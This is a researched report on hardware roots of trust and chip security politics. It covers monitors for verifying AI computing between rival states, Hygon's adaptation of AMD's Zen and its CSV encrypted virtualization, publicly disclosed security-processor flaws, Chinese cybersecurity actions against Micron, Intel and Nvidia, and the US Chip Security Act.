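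A more fully independent monitor would have its own route to the data it checks, including after boot. No one who could alter the host would control the monitor's firmware key or reference values, and the monitor and the processor would have different makers. Outside experts would also need to be able to test it, for example by altering memory on a running server and checking whether the monitor detected the change without the agent's help.

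### A monitor that answers to two states

The TPCM protects a computer's owner against intruders, but if two rival states were checking each other's AI computing, the owner would be the party under suspicion. To run a prohibited training program, the inspected state could add the program's hash to the approved list in its own management centre. A TPCM with no fault or hidden function would then accept the program.

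Both states would still want the monitor to start first, check the firmware before the host runs, and be impossible for the host to alter. Signed reports would also be useful. In *基于TPCM可信根的可信网络连接设计与实现*, the TPCM measures its computer and signs the results so that another computer can decide whether to accept a connection. An inspector could use similar reports if it trusted the signing key and both states had agreed on the reference values.

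| Feature | In a TPCM | In a monitor for two states |
|---|---|---|
| Starting first | Protects the owner from altered firmware | Useful to both |
| Policy and reference values | Come from the owner's management centre | Both states must approve them |
| Data from the running host | Comes largely through an agent in the host | Needs a route that the inspected state cannot falsify |
| Access to memory | The TPCM can reach everything | The inspected state would want strict limits |
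| Control of the host | Can stop programs or restart the server | The inspected state would probably allow reports only |
| Firmware updates | Depend on the supplier's key | Neither state should be able to make one alone |

Access to memory would be the hardest feature to adapt. A monitor that can read everything could copy an AI model or military data, so the inspected state would want it to read as little as possible. But a prohibited program could be hidden in any memory the monitor does not read. The owner of a TPCM does not face this conflict, because it owns both the data and the monitor.

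The power to stop programs is easier to give up, because an inspector only needs to learn about a violation. The two governments can then decide what to do. A rival's monitor that could disable processor cores could be used to sabotage the inspected state's data centre. Without that power, a mistaken measurement would also do less damage.

The TPCM is designed for an owner who wants it to work, so it mainly has to resist software attacks. An inspected state, however, would have physical possession of the server and could open it, replace the BMC card or put a device between the monitor and the memory it reads. Each state might therefore want its own monitor, or parts that both had examined, along with seals and inspections to show that nobody had changed the hardware.

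## Bringing a foreign processor under domestic control: Hygon and AMD's Zen

Even a monitor that starts before the main processor cannot inspect that processor's circuits. Hygon, a Chinese chip company, tried to gain control of the processor itself. It licensed AMD's Zen design and replaced the cryptographic algorithms in its security processor, a small processor inside the larger chip that holds keys, starts the chip and signs attestations. Public Linux code documents this change well, but there is much less evidence about who wrote the code that starts the chip, who can sign updates to it, and which factory makes the newer models.

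### The joint ventures of 2016

Most servers use the x86 instruction set, and Intel's and AMD's patents make it hard for anyone else to sell x86 processors without a licence. In 2016 AMD needed money and China wanted a fast x86 processor of its own, according to Cutress and Wilson's *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* (2020), an independent hardware review. AMD and the Chinese company THATIC set up two joint ventures. THATIC is now Hygon Information Technology, which listed on the Shanghai stock market in August 2022.

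| Joint venture | AMD's share | THATIC's share | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) | 51% | 49% | Received AMD's design and ordered the silicon |
| Haiguang Integrated Circuit | 30% | 70% | Requested changes, then packaged and sold the processors |

Under the arrangement, AMD held a majority of HMC, which received its design, and THATIC held a majority of Haiguang Integrated Circuit, which sold the product. HMC could sell only to Haiguang Integrated Circuit. Cutress and Wilson explain that the processor could count as Chinese because HMC supplied the design, even though the design came from AMD.

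Both ventures owed AMD licence fees. Hygon's second reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2022) puts these at $71 million for HMC and $309 million for Haiguang Integrated Circuit, covering processors and graphics chips. AMD was also due a percentage of sales and a share of any profits. Cutress and Wilson give a lower value of $293 million for the original deal and estimate that AMD had received about $200 million when American restrictions interrupted it.

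Accounts differ on who owned THATIC, the Chinese parent. Cutress and Wilson write that AMD held at least 51 percent, but AMD is not among the shareholders listed in Hygon's listing announcement (2022). They may have confused THATIC with HMC. American officials called Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, the majority owner. According to the announcement, Sugon held 36.44 percent at the time, which made it the largest shareholder but not a majority owner. Hygon maintains that no shareholder controls it.

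### What AMD handed over

AMD licensed one processor core to HMC, with suggested layouts for a complete chip. According to Cutress and Wilson, HMC then gave its sister company floorplans, which show where each block sits on the chip. HMC did not share the RTL, the code that describes the circuits' logic. The sister company proposed changes, and AMD engineers at HMC approved or rejected them. HMC ordered the finished design from the contract manufacturer GlobalFoundries and sold the silicon to its sister company, which packaged it in China.

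A floorplan shows an engineer where the security processor is and how large it is, but unlike RTL, it does not show the logic, so the engineer cannot check it for a hidden function. If Cutress and Wilson's account is complete, the Chinese side was asking for changes to a chip it could not fully inspect.

Hygon claims to have had much deeper access. It told the exchange in March 2022 that it had replaced some of the licensed circuit blocks, modified the related source code and fully developed the processor's security module. It also said it had improved the microcode, the low-level instructions that determine how a processor carries out complex operations.

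In CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations*, AMD said that it licensed a single generation of processor core and that this core was slower than AMD's first server chips. A spokesperson said protections in the design left no "practical way" to reverse engineer it or extend it from one generation to the next.

Each company had a motive for its version of events. AMD was answering a Wall Street Journal report that it had given China important supercomputing technology, while Hygon was trying to convince a stock exchange that it had mastered what it had licensed. The two accounts may be compatible. Hygon includes HMC in its consolidated financial statements, and its listing announcement names many HMC engineers among its core staff. Hygon may therefore have modified source code through HMC, under AMD's supervision, without that code reaching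 the sister company. Neither account establishes who wrote the first code that runs in the security processor.

### The Entity List decision

On 24 June 2019 the US Commerce Department put THATIC, both joint ventures, Sugon and a Chinese military computing institute on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send them anything covered by American export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) adds a presumption of denial, which means officials will normally refuse the licence. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that the restriction also applies to suppliers outside the United States.

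The Bureau was concerned about supercomputing. Sugon was one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations per second, and it had publicly acknowledged having military customers. The Bureau listed THATIC and the joint ventures because of their ownership links to Sugon. It did not mention the security processor or Chinese cryptography.

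AMD said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments from 2015 onwards and that no agency had objected to the ventures. After the listing, AMD stopped giving them technical assistance, but HMC kept the design it already had. Hygon probably did not miss out on a newer version of Zen as a result, because AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said earlier that month that AMD was not licensing one.

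The dates also complicate Hygon's claim that it developed its later products alone. One customer received samples of the second-generation processor in June 2019, the month of the listing, so engineers must have finished most of the design while AMD was still helping. The third generation is better evidence of what Hygon could do without AMD.

Manufacturing is harder to trace. Cutress and Wilson thought the listing would also restrict HMC's orders from GlobalFoundries and might end the arrangement. Yet Hygon released its second-generation processor, the 7285, in early 2020 and sold it to several computer makers that year. Hygon told the exchange that the 7285 used a 14-nanometre process but did not name the factory. It also warned that it had not renewed its contracts with some suppliers of chip design software.

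The licence still ties Hygon to AMD. In 2022, Hygon told investors that nothing had yet stopped it from using the licensed technology, but that political changes could. The agreement also gives AMD rights to whatever Hygon develops from that technology. Hygon calls this normal in the industry and thinks AMD is unlikely to use the rights, but admits that sharing makes trade secrets harder to protect. This clause might concern a state that wants to keep the details of a security module from foreign companies.

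### Replacing the algorithms

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which are software computers that share a physical server. The server's software, the host, can normally read all their memory. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. The security processor manages the keys and keeps them from the host.

On 15 April 2019, ten weeks before the Entity List decision, a Hygon engineer proposed changes to Linux so that it could use Hygon's version of SEV. This version followed AMD's workflow but used China's standard algorithms, with SM2 replacing RSA, ECDSA and ECDH, SM3 replacing SHA, and SM4 replacing AES (Feng, 2019, *Add Hygon SEV support*).

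The six patches added 287 lines and reused most of AMD's code, so the two security processors had almost the same interface to Linux. This is good evidence that Hygon started from AMD's interface and could change the cryptography behind it. It reveals little about the firmware inside the chip, because Linux can only send commands to that firmware.

Most of the new code deals with key exchange. Before sending secrets to a virtual machine, its owner must agree on a key with the security processor without letting the host learn it. With ECDH, each side multiplies its own private key by the other's public key. If the owner's private key is d₁, the chip's is d₂ and G is a fixed point on the curve, the public keys are P₁ = d₁G and P₂ = d₂G, and both sides get the same result:

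d₁P₂ = d₂P₁ = d₁d₂G

In the SM2 exchange, each side also picks a random number, r₁ or r₂, and sends the matching public value, R₁ = r₁G or R₂ = r₂G. Both sides calculate two further numbers, c₁ from R₁ and c₂ from R₂. The owner then computes the left side of this equation and the chip computes the right:

(d₁ + c₁r₁)(P₂ + c₂R₂) = (d₂ + c₂r₂)(P₁ + c₁R₁)

Both sides equal (d₁ + c₁r₁)(d₂ + c₂r₂)G, and the owner and the chip derive their shared key from this value. AMD's interface had no way to ask the chip for R₂, so Feng added a command for it. Two more commands let the owner and the chip compare hashes of the key to confirm that they derived the same one.

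The extra random numbers help protect past exchanges. If someone recorded the exchange and later extracted d₂ from the chip, they could calculate a plain ECDH shared key from d₂ and P₁. With SM2 they would also need r₂, which the chip has no reason to keep. They could still use d₂ to impersonate the chip in a new exchange.

Feng tested the patches on Hygon's Dhyana Plus server processor and on AMD's EPYC. Cutress and Wilson took this to mean that the Chinese algorithms also worked on EPYC, but Feng claimed only that the patches had no side effects on AMD's version.

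### Following one attestation

Suppose a hospital rents a virtual machine on a Hygon server and wants to know what the machine is running before sending it patient records. When the host launches the machine, the security processor computes an SM3 hash of the machine's initial contents. The hospital then sends a random number, and the security processor signs a report containing that number and the hash.

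Next, the hospital has to establish that the signature came from a genuine chip. The open-source software that checks these reports verifies a chain of keys. A platform endorsement key signs the report, and a chip endorsement key, unique to the processor, certifies the platform key. A Hygon signing key certifies the chip key, and Hygon's root key certifies the signing key. Nothing certifies the root key except itself, so the hospital has to decide whether to trust Hygon.

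AMD's original certificate chain has the same structure. For each generation of EPYC, AMD publishes certificates for its root and signing keys. It also runs a website where customers can get the certificate for an individual chip.

| Key | First-generation AMD SEV | Hygon |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | AMD's (ARK) | Hygon's (HRK) |
| Signing key | AMD's (ASK) | Hygon's (HSK) |
| Chip endorsement key (CEK) | Certified by AMD | Certified by Hygon |
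| Platform endorsement key (PEK) | Certified by the chip key | Certified by the chip key |
| Algorithms | RSA, ECDSA and SHA | SM2 and SM3 |

The Hygon chain contains no AMD key, so someone who stole AMD's root key could not use it to forge a Hygon report. This is a greater change than the new algorithms, because if Hygon had switched to SM2 but left AMD in control of the root key, AMD could still have certified a fake chip.

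Hygon and any Chinese authority with power over it can now do that instead. As with a TPM, a factory that kept a copy of the secret behind a chip's endorsement key could also imitate the chip, even without Hygon's root key. Hygon's reply to the exchange does not cover how each chip gets that secret.

### Three generations of CSV

Hygon now calls its technology China Secure Virtualization (CSV). *HYGON Secure Virtualization* (Jiang), which Hygon engineers wrote for the Linux kernel, describes what each version protects. *1st patchset for CSV3* (wojiaohanliyang, 2024), by a Hygon contributor to a Chinese Linux project, matches the versions to processors.

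| Version | Processor | What it adds | Nearest AMD feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV1 | Hygon 2 | Encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own SM4 key | SEV |
| CSV2 | Hygon 3 | Also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers | SEV-ES |
| CSV3 | Hygon 5 | Blocks the host from reading or changing private memory | SEV-SNP |

CSV1 protects data in memory, but whenever a virtual machine pauses, the host can read the registers, the small stores that hold the numbers the processor is working on. These may contain a password or part of a key. CSV2 prevents the host from reading the registers.

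Encryption alone does not stop the host from rearranging memory. The host normally keeps the nested page table, which translates a virtual machine's memory addresses into physical ones. Suppose the hospital's machine runs a public website. A malicious host could change the table so that the home page's memory address leads to a patient record. When someone requested the home page, the virtual machine would decrypt the record with its own key, as it does all its memory, and send it to the visitor, so the host would not need the key.

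CSV3 moves control of the table that maps the virtual machine's memory from the host to the security processor. The host provides a block of memory, and the security processor maps it for the virtual machine and configures isolation hardware to block outside access. To share data with the host, the virtual machine must send the security processor a request to change a page from private to shared. The host passes on the request but cannot alter the machine's private data.

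This protection makes memory use less flexible, because an administrator has to reserve memory for CSV3 when the server starts and can reserve at most 80 percent of the total. In Jiang's example, a 64 GB server that reserves half its memory for CSV3 cannot run a CSV1 or CSV2 virtual machine larger than 32 GB.

CSV3 is also the best public evidence that Hygon can design security features without AMD. wojiaohanliyang says the interfaces of CSV1 and CSV2 are compatible with AMD's SEV and SEV-ES, but does not say this of CSV3. AMD introduced its own defence against a host that remaps memory, SEV-SNP, with its third generation of EPYC, while Hygon had licensed only the first generation of Zen. So Hygon probably designed CSV3 itself, though it could have studied AMD's published specifications. CSV3 also gives the security processor's firmware more to do, so whoever can sign that firmware has more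 power over the virtual machines.

### Adding a TPM as a second root

In a 2025 post published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry group for cloud software, engineers described a system that combines Hygon's attestation with a TPM. They reported that a first version was already supporting real applications on CSV, but did not name the customer or give the number of servers. They were also working on versions for AMD and Intel processors.

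Their reason was that encrypted virtual machines tie attestation to the processor's manufacturer. A large company might want to share the root of trust with an internal authority or one that its whole industry trusts. Replacing the processor would be expensive, but TPMs are cheap and standardised.

The system works in three stages:

1. The server's physical TPM creates an attestation key and keeps the private half. A certificate authority of the company's choice certifies the public half.
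2. Each new virtual machine gets a virtual TPM, which is software that behaves like the chip and runs in a protected area of the machine. The virtual TPM creates its own key and, through the host and the physical TPM, obtains a certificate for it.
3. The virtual TPM measures what the machine loads and signs a report. A checker follows the certificates from the authority to the physical TPM, then to the virtual one, and can ask for the processor's own report as well.

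If a checker requires both reports, a stolen Hygon key alone is not enough to pass. The company can also refuse to certify a server even if Hygon vouches for it. Both safeguards increase control over who vouches for a machine.

However, the two roots are not fully independent, because the virtual TPM runs in memory that the processor protects. An attacker who took over Hygon's security processor could probably read the virtual TPM's key and sign false reports with it, and the physical TPM would not detect this. The host also relays the request for the virtual TPM's certificate, so unless the authority first checks a report from the processor, a malicious host might obtain a certificate for a virtual TPM outside protected memory. CNCF's post does not explain how the authority prevents this.

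The second root therefore protects mainly against misuse of the processor maker's certificates, and much less against a fault or hidden function in the processor.

### Flaws that may have come with the design

AMD's first-generation security processor has a poor record against attackers who control the server. In 2019 German researchers showed that they could run their own code on the security processor of a first-generation EPYC and extract its chip endorsement key. With that key, a dishonest cloud company could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. AMD had already fixed the underlying firmware faults, but the chips still accepted older firmware, so an attacker could reinstall the faulty version.

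In 2021 researchers briefly disturbed the processor's voltage at the right moment during startup, which made the security processor accept firmware that AMD had not signed. The attack worked on three generations of Zen. It requires physical access to the server, which a data centre's owner always has but an ordinary intruder rarely does.

Microcode had a similar problem. Google researchers disclosed in 2025 that several generations of Zen, including the first, checked the signatures on microcode updates with a weak method, so someone with full administrative control of a server could load their own microcode.

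Switching to Chinese algorithms would not fix any of these faults, because a stolen SM2 key is as useful to a forger as a stolen ECDSA key. Whether Hygon's chips share the faults depends largely on how much of AMD's startup code and signature checking Hygon kept. A security module written entirely by Hygon might avoid AMD's firmware faults, but it could have new ones and would not necessarily resist a voltage attack.

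AMD's later chips partly solve the problem of old firmware by using a versioned endorsement key, which depends on the firmware version as well as the chip. Someone who installs old firmware and extracts a key gets one that a careful checker will reject. Hygon's chain has a chip endorsement key like the one in AMD's first generation, so a buyer should ask whether the chip refuses old firmware.

Cutress and Wilson tested the speed of two Hygon systems but not their security. The cache sizes and basic layout matched first-generation Zen, but many instructions ran more slowly. They suspected that AMD had slowed these instructions down to satisfy American export rules.

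In the test, the instructions that supply random numbers were much slower on the server processor, which suggests that somebody had changed the generator or the microcode that controls it. The test did not examine whether the numbers were predictable. Anyone who can predict the random number behind an SM2 signature can calculate the private key, so the generator would be a good place for a security tester to start.

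It is unclear whether anyone outside Hygon has tried the published AMD attacks on its chips. A tester could check whether a Hygon processor accepts an old firmware version, then repeat the voltage attack. If both failed, that would support Hygon's claim to have strengthened the security module. If either succeeded, that would show that the flaws remained after Hygon took over the design.

### What Hygon controls

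In the table below, "documented" means that public code or an independent review supports the answer, "claimed" means that only Hygon's statements support it, and "unknown" means that none of these sources settles it.

| Question | Answer for Hygon | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the algorithms? | CSV uses SM2, SM3 and SM4 | Documented |
| Who issues the keys? | Hygon's root key certifies each chip | Documented |
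| | Who installs the chip's secret, and whether copies exist | Unknown |
| Who signs the firmware? | Hygon developed the security module | Claimed |
| | Who wrote the first boot code and holds the key that verifies later firmware | Unknown |
| | Hygon improved the microcode | Claimed |
| | Who can sign microcode updates | Unknown |
| Who owns the design? | The early processors use AMD's Zen core | Documented |
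| | Hygon replaced circuit blocks and changed source code | Claimed |
| Who makes the chip? | GlobalFoundries made the first generation, and Hygon packaged it in China | Documented |
| | Which factory makes later generations | Unknown |

The most important open question is whose signature the processor's firmware needs. The first boot code is normally part of the silicon and cannot be replaced after manufacture. If it still accepts firmware signed by AMD, AMD could in principle install its own firmware on a Hygon processor and read every key in it, despite the Chinese algorithms and certificates. AMD can no longer do this if Hygon replaced the verification key before the first chips were produced. Hygon could settle much of this question by publishing the verification key and letting an outside laboratory compare it with the one in the chip.

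Microcode is a separate question because it runs in the main processor cores, not in the security processor. Someone who can sign a microcode update can change how the processor carries out an instruction, for instance by making the random number instructions return predictable values. AMD's microcode for Hygon already differed from its ordinary version, according to Cutress and Wilson, but this does not show who has held the signing key since 2019.

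For its early processors, Hygon bought designs from foreign suppliers other than AMD for the circuits that connect the chip to memory, expansion cards and USB devices. Hygon told the stock exchange in 2022 that it had found Chinese replacements, or made its own, for the generation then in development. Replacing the foreign designs reduces Hygon's exposure to export controls. It may also improve security, since data passes through these circuits, but only if someone has examined the replacements.

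Despite these gaps, the central government's 2024 specification for desktop computers includes Hygon among its Chinese suppliers. For that purpose, at least, the government treats a processor derived from an American design as domestic enough.

### The C86-5G

Hygon's newest server processor, the C86-5G, may end the company's reliance on Zen. Tom's Hardware reports that the previous four series all used licensed AMD technology, and that Hygon says the new one has a "new self-developed microarchitecture". A microarchitecture is the internal organisation of a processor core, as distinct from the instructions it executes. ServerNews, citing unnamed online sources, reports that the chip has up to 128 cores and that production has begun.

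The most telling detail is that each core can run four threads, or streams of instructions, at once, while Zen cores run two. Supporting four would be hard without extensive changes to the core, and a buyer could confirm the number in minutes with ordinary software. It still would not show that Hygon designed the core from scratch, because a company can heavily modify a licensed core over several generations.

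Neither outlet had tested the chip. Better evidence would include measurements of how the core handles individual instructions, like those Cutress and Wilson made in 2020, and photographs of the silicon to compare with Zen. A core without AMD technology would make Hygon less vulnerable to the loss of its licence, although it would still use the x86 instruction set and might need rights to Intel's and AMD's patents.

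A new core would not necessarily come with a new security processor. *Add support to identify PSPCCP/NTBCCP on Hygon 4th CPUs* (wojiaohanliyang, March 2024) proposed Linux code to recognise a component called PSPCCP in Hygon's fourth-generation chips. PSP is AMD's older name for its security processor. Hygon may have kept the name but replaced the whole design, or it may still use parts of AMD's. The origin of that component matters more for attestation than the number of threads in a core.

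## Facing a Chinese cybersecurity review: Micron, Intel and Nvidia

Hygon sells to the Chinese government because a Chinese company now controls much of what used to be a foreign design. Foreign companies that keep control of their own chips are in a weaker position. In 2023 Micron, an American maker of memory chips, failed a formal Chinese cybersecurity review. A Chinese industry association called for a review of Intel in 2024, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged back doors. The CAC published no technical findings about Micron or Nvidia. The allegations against Intel were much more detailed, but the association that made them has no power to ban products.

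### How a review works

The current Cybersecurity Review Measures took effect on 15 February 2022. They are based on the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the regulations on critical information infrastructure (English text in Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Translation*). Thirteen bodies take part, including the Ministry of State Security and the State Cryptography Administration. The Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the CAC, runs the reviews.

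The buyer normally has to start the process. Before buying a network product, an operator of critical infrastructure must consider the product's possible risks and report the purchase to the office if it might affect national security. Online platforms that hold personal information on more than a million users must also file before listing their shares abroad.

The government can also start a review. Under Article 16, any of the 13 bodies can propose one if it believes a product might affect national security, and the office proceeds once the Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization, a Communist Party body, approves. Article 16 seems to give regulators this power explicitly, although DigiChina (2023), a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, wrote that the measures did not. Suppliers have no procedure for requesting a review of their own products.

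Reviewers assess whether a product could let someone illegally control, disrupt or damage infrastructure, and whether data could leak. They look at how open and transparent the product is and whether the supplier obeys Chinese law. They also consider the risk that supply will stop because of "political, diplomatic, and trade factors". A chip with no technical fault could therefore fail the review because the American government might block its sale.

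The buyer submits a declaration, the contract and an analysis of the effect on national security. It must also get the supplier to promise, among other things, not to use the product to take data or control equipment illegally, and not to cut off supply or technical support "without reasonable grounds". An American company could make that last promise honestly and then receive an order from Washington to stop deliveries. The measures do not specify whether obeying such an order would count as reasonable grounds. The office can also demand further material from the supplier, and the measures set no limit on what it may ask for, although reviewers must keep trade secrets confidential.

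| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a reported purchase needs a review | 10 working days |
| Preliminary review | 30 working days, or 45 in complex cases |
| Comments from the other bodies | 15 working days |
| Special procedure if the bodies disagree | Usually 90 working days, with extensions possible |

A complex case can take 70 working days, and a disputed one 160 or more. The time companies spend preparing extra material does not count toward these totals.

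The office sends its conclusion in writing to the "party", which the measures define as the infrastructure operator or online platform. The measures do not entitle the supplier to the reasons or require the office to publish them. A supplier that thinks the reviewers were biased or leaked its secrets can complain to the office or another department, but the measures provide no appeal against the conclusion itself.

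China amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendment mainly changed the penalties and left the review procedure largely alone. An operator that uses a product that has failed or skipped a required review still faces a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. The authorities can now also set a deadline for removing the effect on national security. The maximum fine for the most serious security failures rose to 10 million yuan. The amendment also widened the government's power to act against foreign organisations that endanger Chinese networks. Because the buyer is fined for using a failed product, a cautious operator has a reason to avoid a supplier whose products might later fail a review.

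### Micron

The CAC announced its review of Micron on 31 March 2023. The notice, which DigiChina translated in full, was one long sentence followed by a standard closing. It mentioned the supply chain of critical infrastructure, possible product problems and national security, but did not identify a specific product, fault or incident.

The review was also unusually broad, covering everything Micron sold in China. DigiChina had understood the review system as judging each product in each use, so that a device might be acceptable in a factory but not at the centre of the power grid.

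On 21 May the CAC announced that Micron had failed the review. The CAC said Micron's products had relatively serious security problems that posed a major risk to the supply chain of critical infrastructure, and told operators of that infrastructure to stop buying them. It did not describe the problems. The review had taken about 33 working days, so the bodies involved probably agreed without the special procedure.

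The order did not stop phone makers or other ordinary companies from buying Micron's chips, or require operators to remove chips they already had. It could still affect companies that are not designated operators, because China publishes no full list of operators and a company that supplies one might prefer to avoid Micron altogether.

Micron told investors on 16 June 2023 that companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong provided about a quarter of its worldwide revenue, and that about half of this, or roughly an eighth of the total, was at risk. The same day, it announced an investment of 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in its chip packaging plant in Xi'an, but this did not lead China to reverse the order. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered. Micron planned to keep selling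 to Chinese car and phone makers, and to two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad.

The reviewers may have found a real fault. Micron's solid-state drives contain their own processors and firmware, and malicious firmware could alter files as a computer reads them. An ordinary memory module is much simpler and has no network connection, so it would be harder to use in an attack. The order did not distinguish between the two, which suggests that the reviewers were concerned about Micron as a supplier at least as much as about a flaw in one product. Fear of a supply interruption or a wish to retaliate for American export controls would apply to everything Micron made.

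Chinese regulators published no fault that Micron could fix, so other foreign suppliers could not learn from the case how to pass a review.

### Intel

On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body with close ties to the CAC, published an article recommending a review of Intel's products. The association complained of crashes in recent desktop processors and of repeated security flaws, including Downfall, disclosed in 2023, which let a program read data that another program had left inside the processor. It also objected to the remote management functions of servers.

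The most serious allegation was that Intel's Management Engine was a back door. The engine is a small computer inside the chips that accompany Intel's processors. It starts before the main processor and has its own firmware, which the owner cannot replace. On many business computers, it lets an administrator start and repair the machine over a network even if the operating system has failed. Intel publicly documents this function, but someone who took control of the engine would have great power over the computer.

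A flaw disclosed in 2017 shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from a back door. To log in to Intel's Management Engine remotely, an administrator's computer had to send a response calculated from the password. The engine compared this with the correct response, but checked only as many characters as it had received. An empty response therefore passed, because there were no characters to compare, and anyone who could reach the interface over a network could take control without a password. Intel fixed the flaw, and there is no public evidence that anyone planted it, but an engineer who wanted to hide a back door could have written the same code.

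The association also cited a hidden switch that Russian researchers found in 2017. The switch turns off most of the Management Engine once the computer has started, and its name refers to High Assurance Platform, an NSA programme. Intel said it had added the switch at the request of computer makers whose customers were evaluating the programme. According to the association, the switch allowed the NSA to protect its own computers while leaving everyone else's exposed.

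The switch suggests that some American government buyers considered the engine a risk and could reduce that risk in a way Intel had not documented for ordinary customers. It does not show that the NSA could enter other people's computers. The German government's 2012 requirements would have ruled out this unequal treatment of buyers, since they called for complete documentation and an off switch for every owner.

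Intel replied that it put product safety and quality first and would communicate with the authorities. China provided 27 percent of its revenue in 2023. The CAC did not announce a review of Intel in the months that followed, so there was no official finding on the allegations. Many of the flaws were real, but the evidence did not show that Intel had deliberately given the American government access to Chinese computers.

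### Nvidia and the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia made for China, with performance reduced to comply with American export rules. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July, about two weeks later, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors in the H20 and supply supporting documents.

The CAC said it was concerned because American lawmakers had called for advanced chips to include tracking functions before export, and because American AI experts had reportedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

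The lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat smuggling. Its central clause, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, would have required exported chips to include location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The bill would also have directed officials to study further mechanisms that could check a chip's workload or slow or disable the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

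Both of the CAC's worries therefore had some basis in American policy debates. But Congress had not passed the bill, and Nvidia had designed the H20 before the bill existed. Someone would have to examine the chip itself to show that it contained either function, and the CAC published no such examination.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that building hidden controls into chips would benefit hackers and hostile states. He distinguished such controls from software that customers choose to run on their own chips.

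The CAC has not published Nvidia's documents or said whether it found them convincing. Unlike Micron's products, the H20 did not formally fail a review, but Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials had advised Chinese companies against using it, especially in work for the government. The Financial Times reported in September that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Neither instruction was public, so the exact terms are uncertain.

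### The H200 in 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the terms included independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. H200s that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25 percent tariff.

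China's position on Nvidia's H200 chip changed several times. In January, Bloomberg's sources expected Beijing to allow commercial purchases but bar the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies from buying it, according to a report reposted by SoylentNews. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) relayed reports of approval in March. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but they had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

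The first Nvidia H200 deliveries to China went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China was now issuing import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

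On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. Nvidia gave no reason. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. American and Chinese restrictions were both in force by then, so the halt is poor evidence that China had found a security problem with the chips.

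The actions against the three companies had quite different legal effects:

| Action | Example | Who acted | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal review | Micron, 2023 | The CAC's review office and the other bodies | Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying |
| Public call for a review | Intel, 2024 | An industry association | None in law |
| Summons | Nvidia, July 2025 | The CAC | Nvidia had to explain itself and supply documents |
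| Purchasing advice | H20, from August 2025 | Officials speaking to buyers | Reported pressure on companies to hold back |
| Import licensing | H200, 2026 | Chinese authorities | Each shipment needed permission |

A foreign company can at least read the rules for a formal review, but when officials privately advise its customers, it may not know who gave the instruction, what the concern was or how long the advice will last. Officials can also withdraw such advice quietly, which suits a government that still wants some of the chips.

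### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

The bill became milder as it moved through Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June its sponsor, Huizenga, proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) required a way to verify whether someone had illegally diverted an exported chip, but not a new part inside the chip. Inspections of data centres could meet this requirement, as could regular statements from a reliable company that all the chips were accounted for.

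Location checks by "ping" would also count. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of t milliseconds means that the chip is at most this far away:

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km. Sanya, the nearest large city in mainland China, is almost 2,000 km away. The operator can delay an answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The chip signs its answer with a key so that another computer near the server cannot answer for a chip that is already in China. Location verification therefore relies on a root of trust to protect the key.

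Huizenga's text also stated that it did not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, limits on where a chip will work, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This would reassure a Chinese buyer only up to a point, because the statement did not forbid such requirements. The text also directed the department to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and allowed it to require some of them later.

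Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the act, which was not yet law, in the final defence bill with minimal changes. Eastland describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad.

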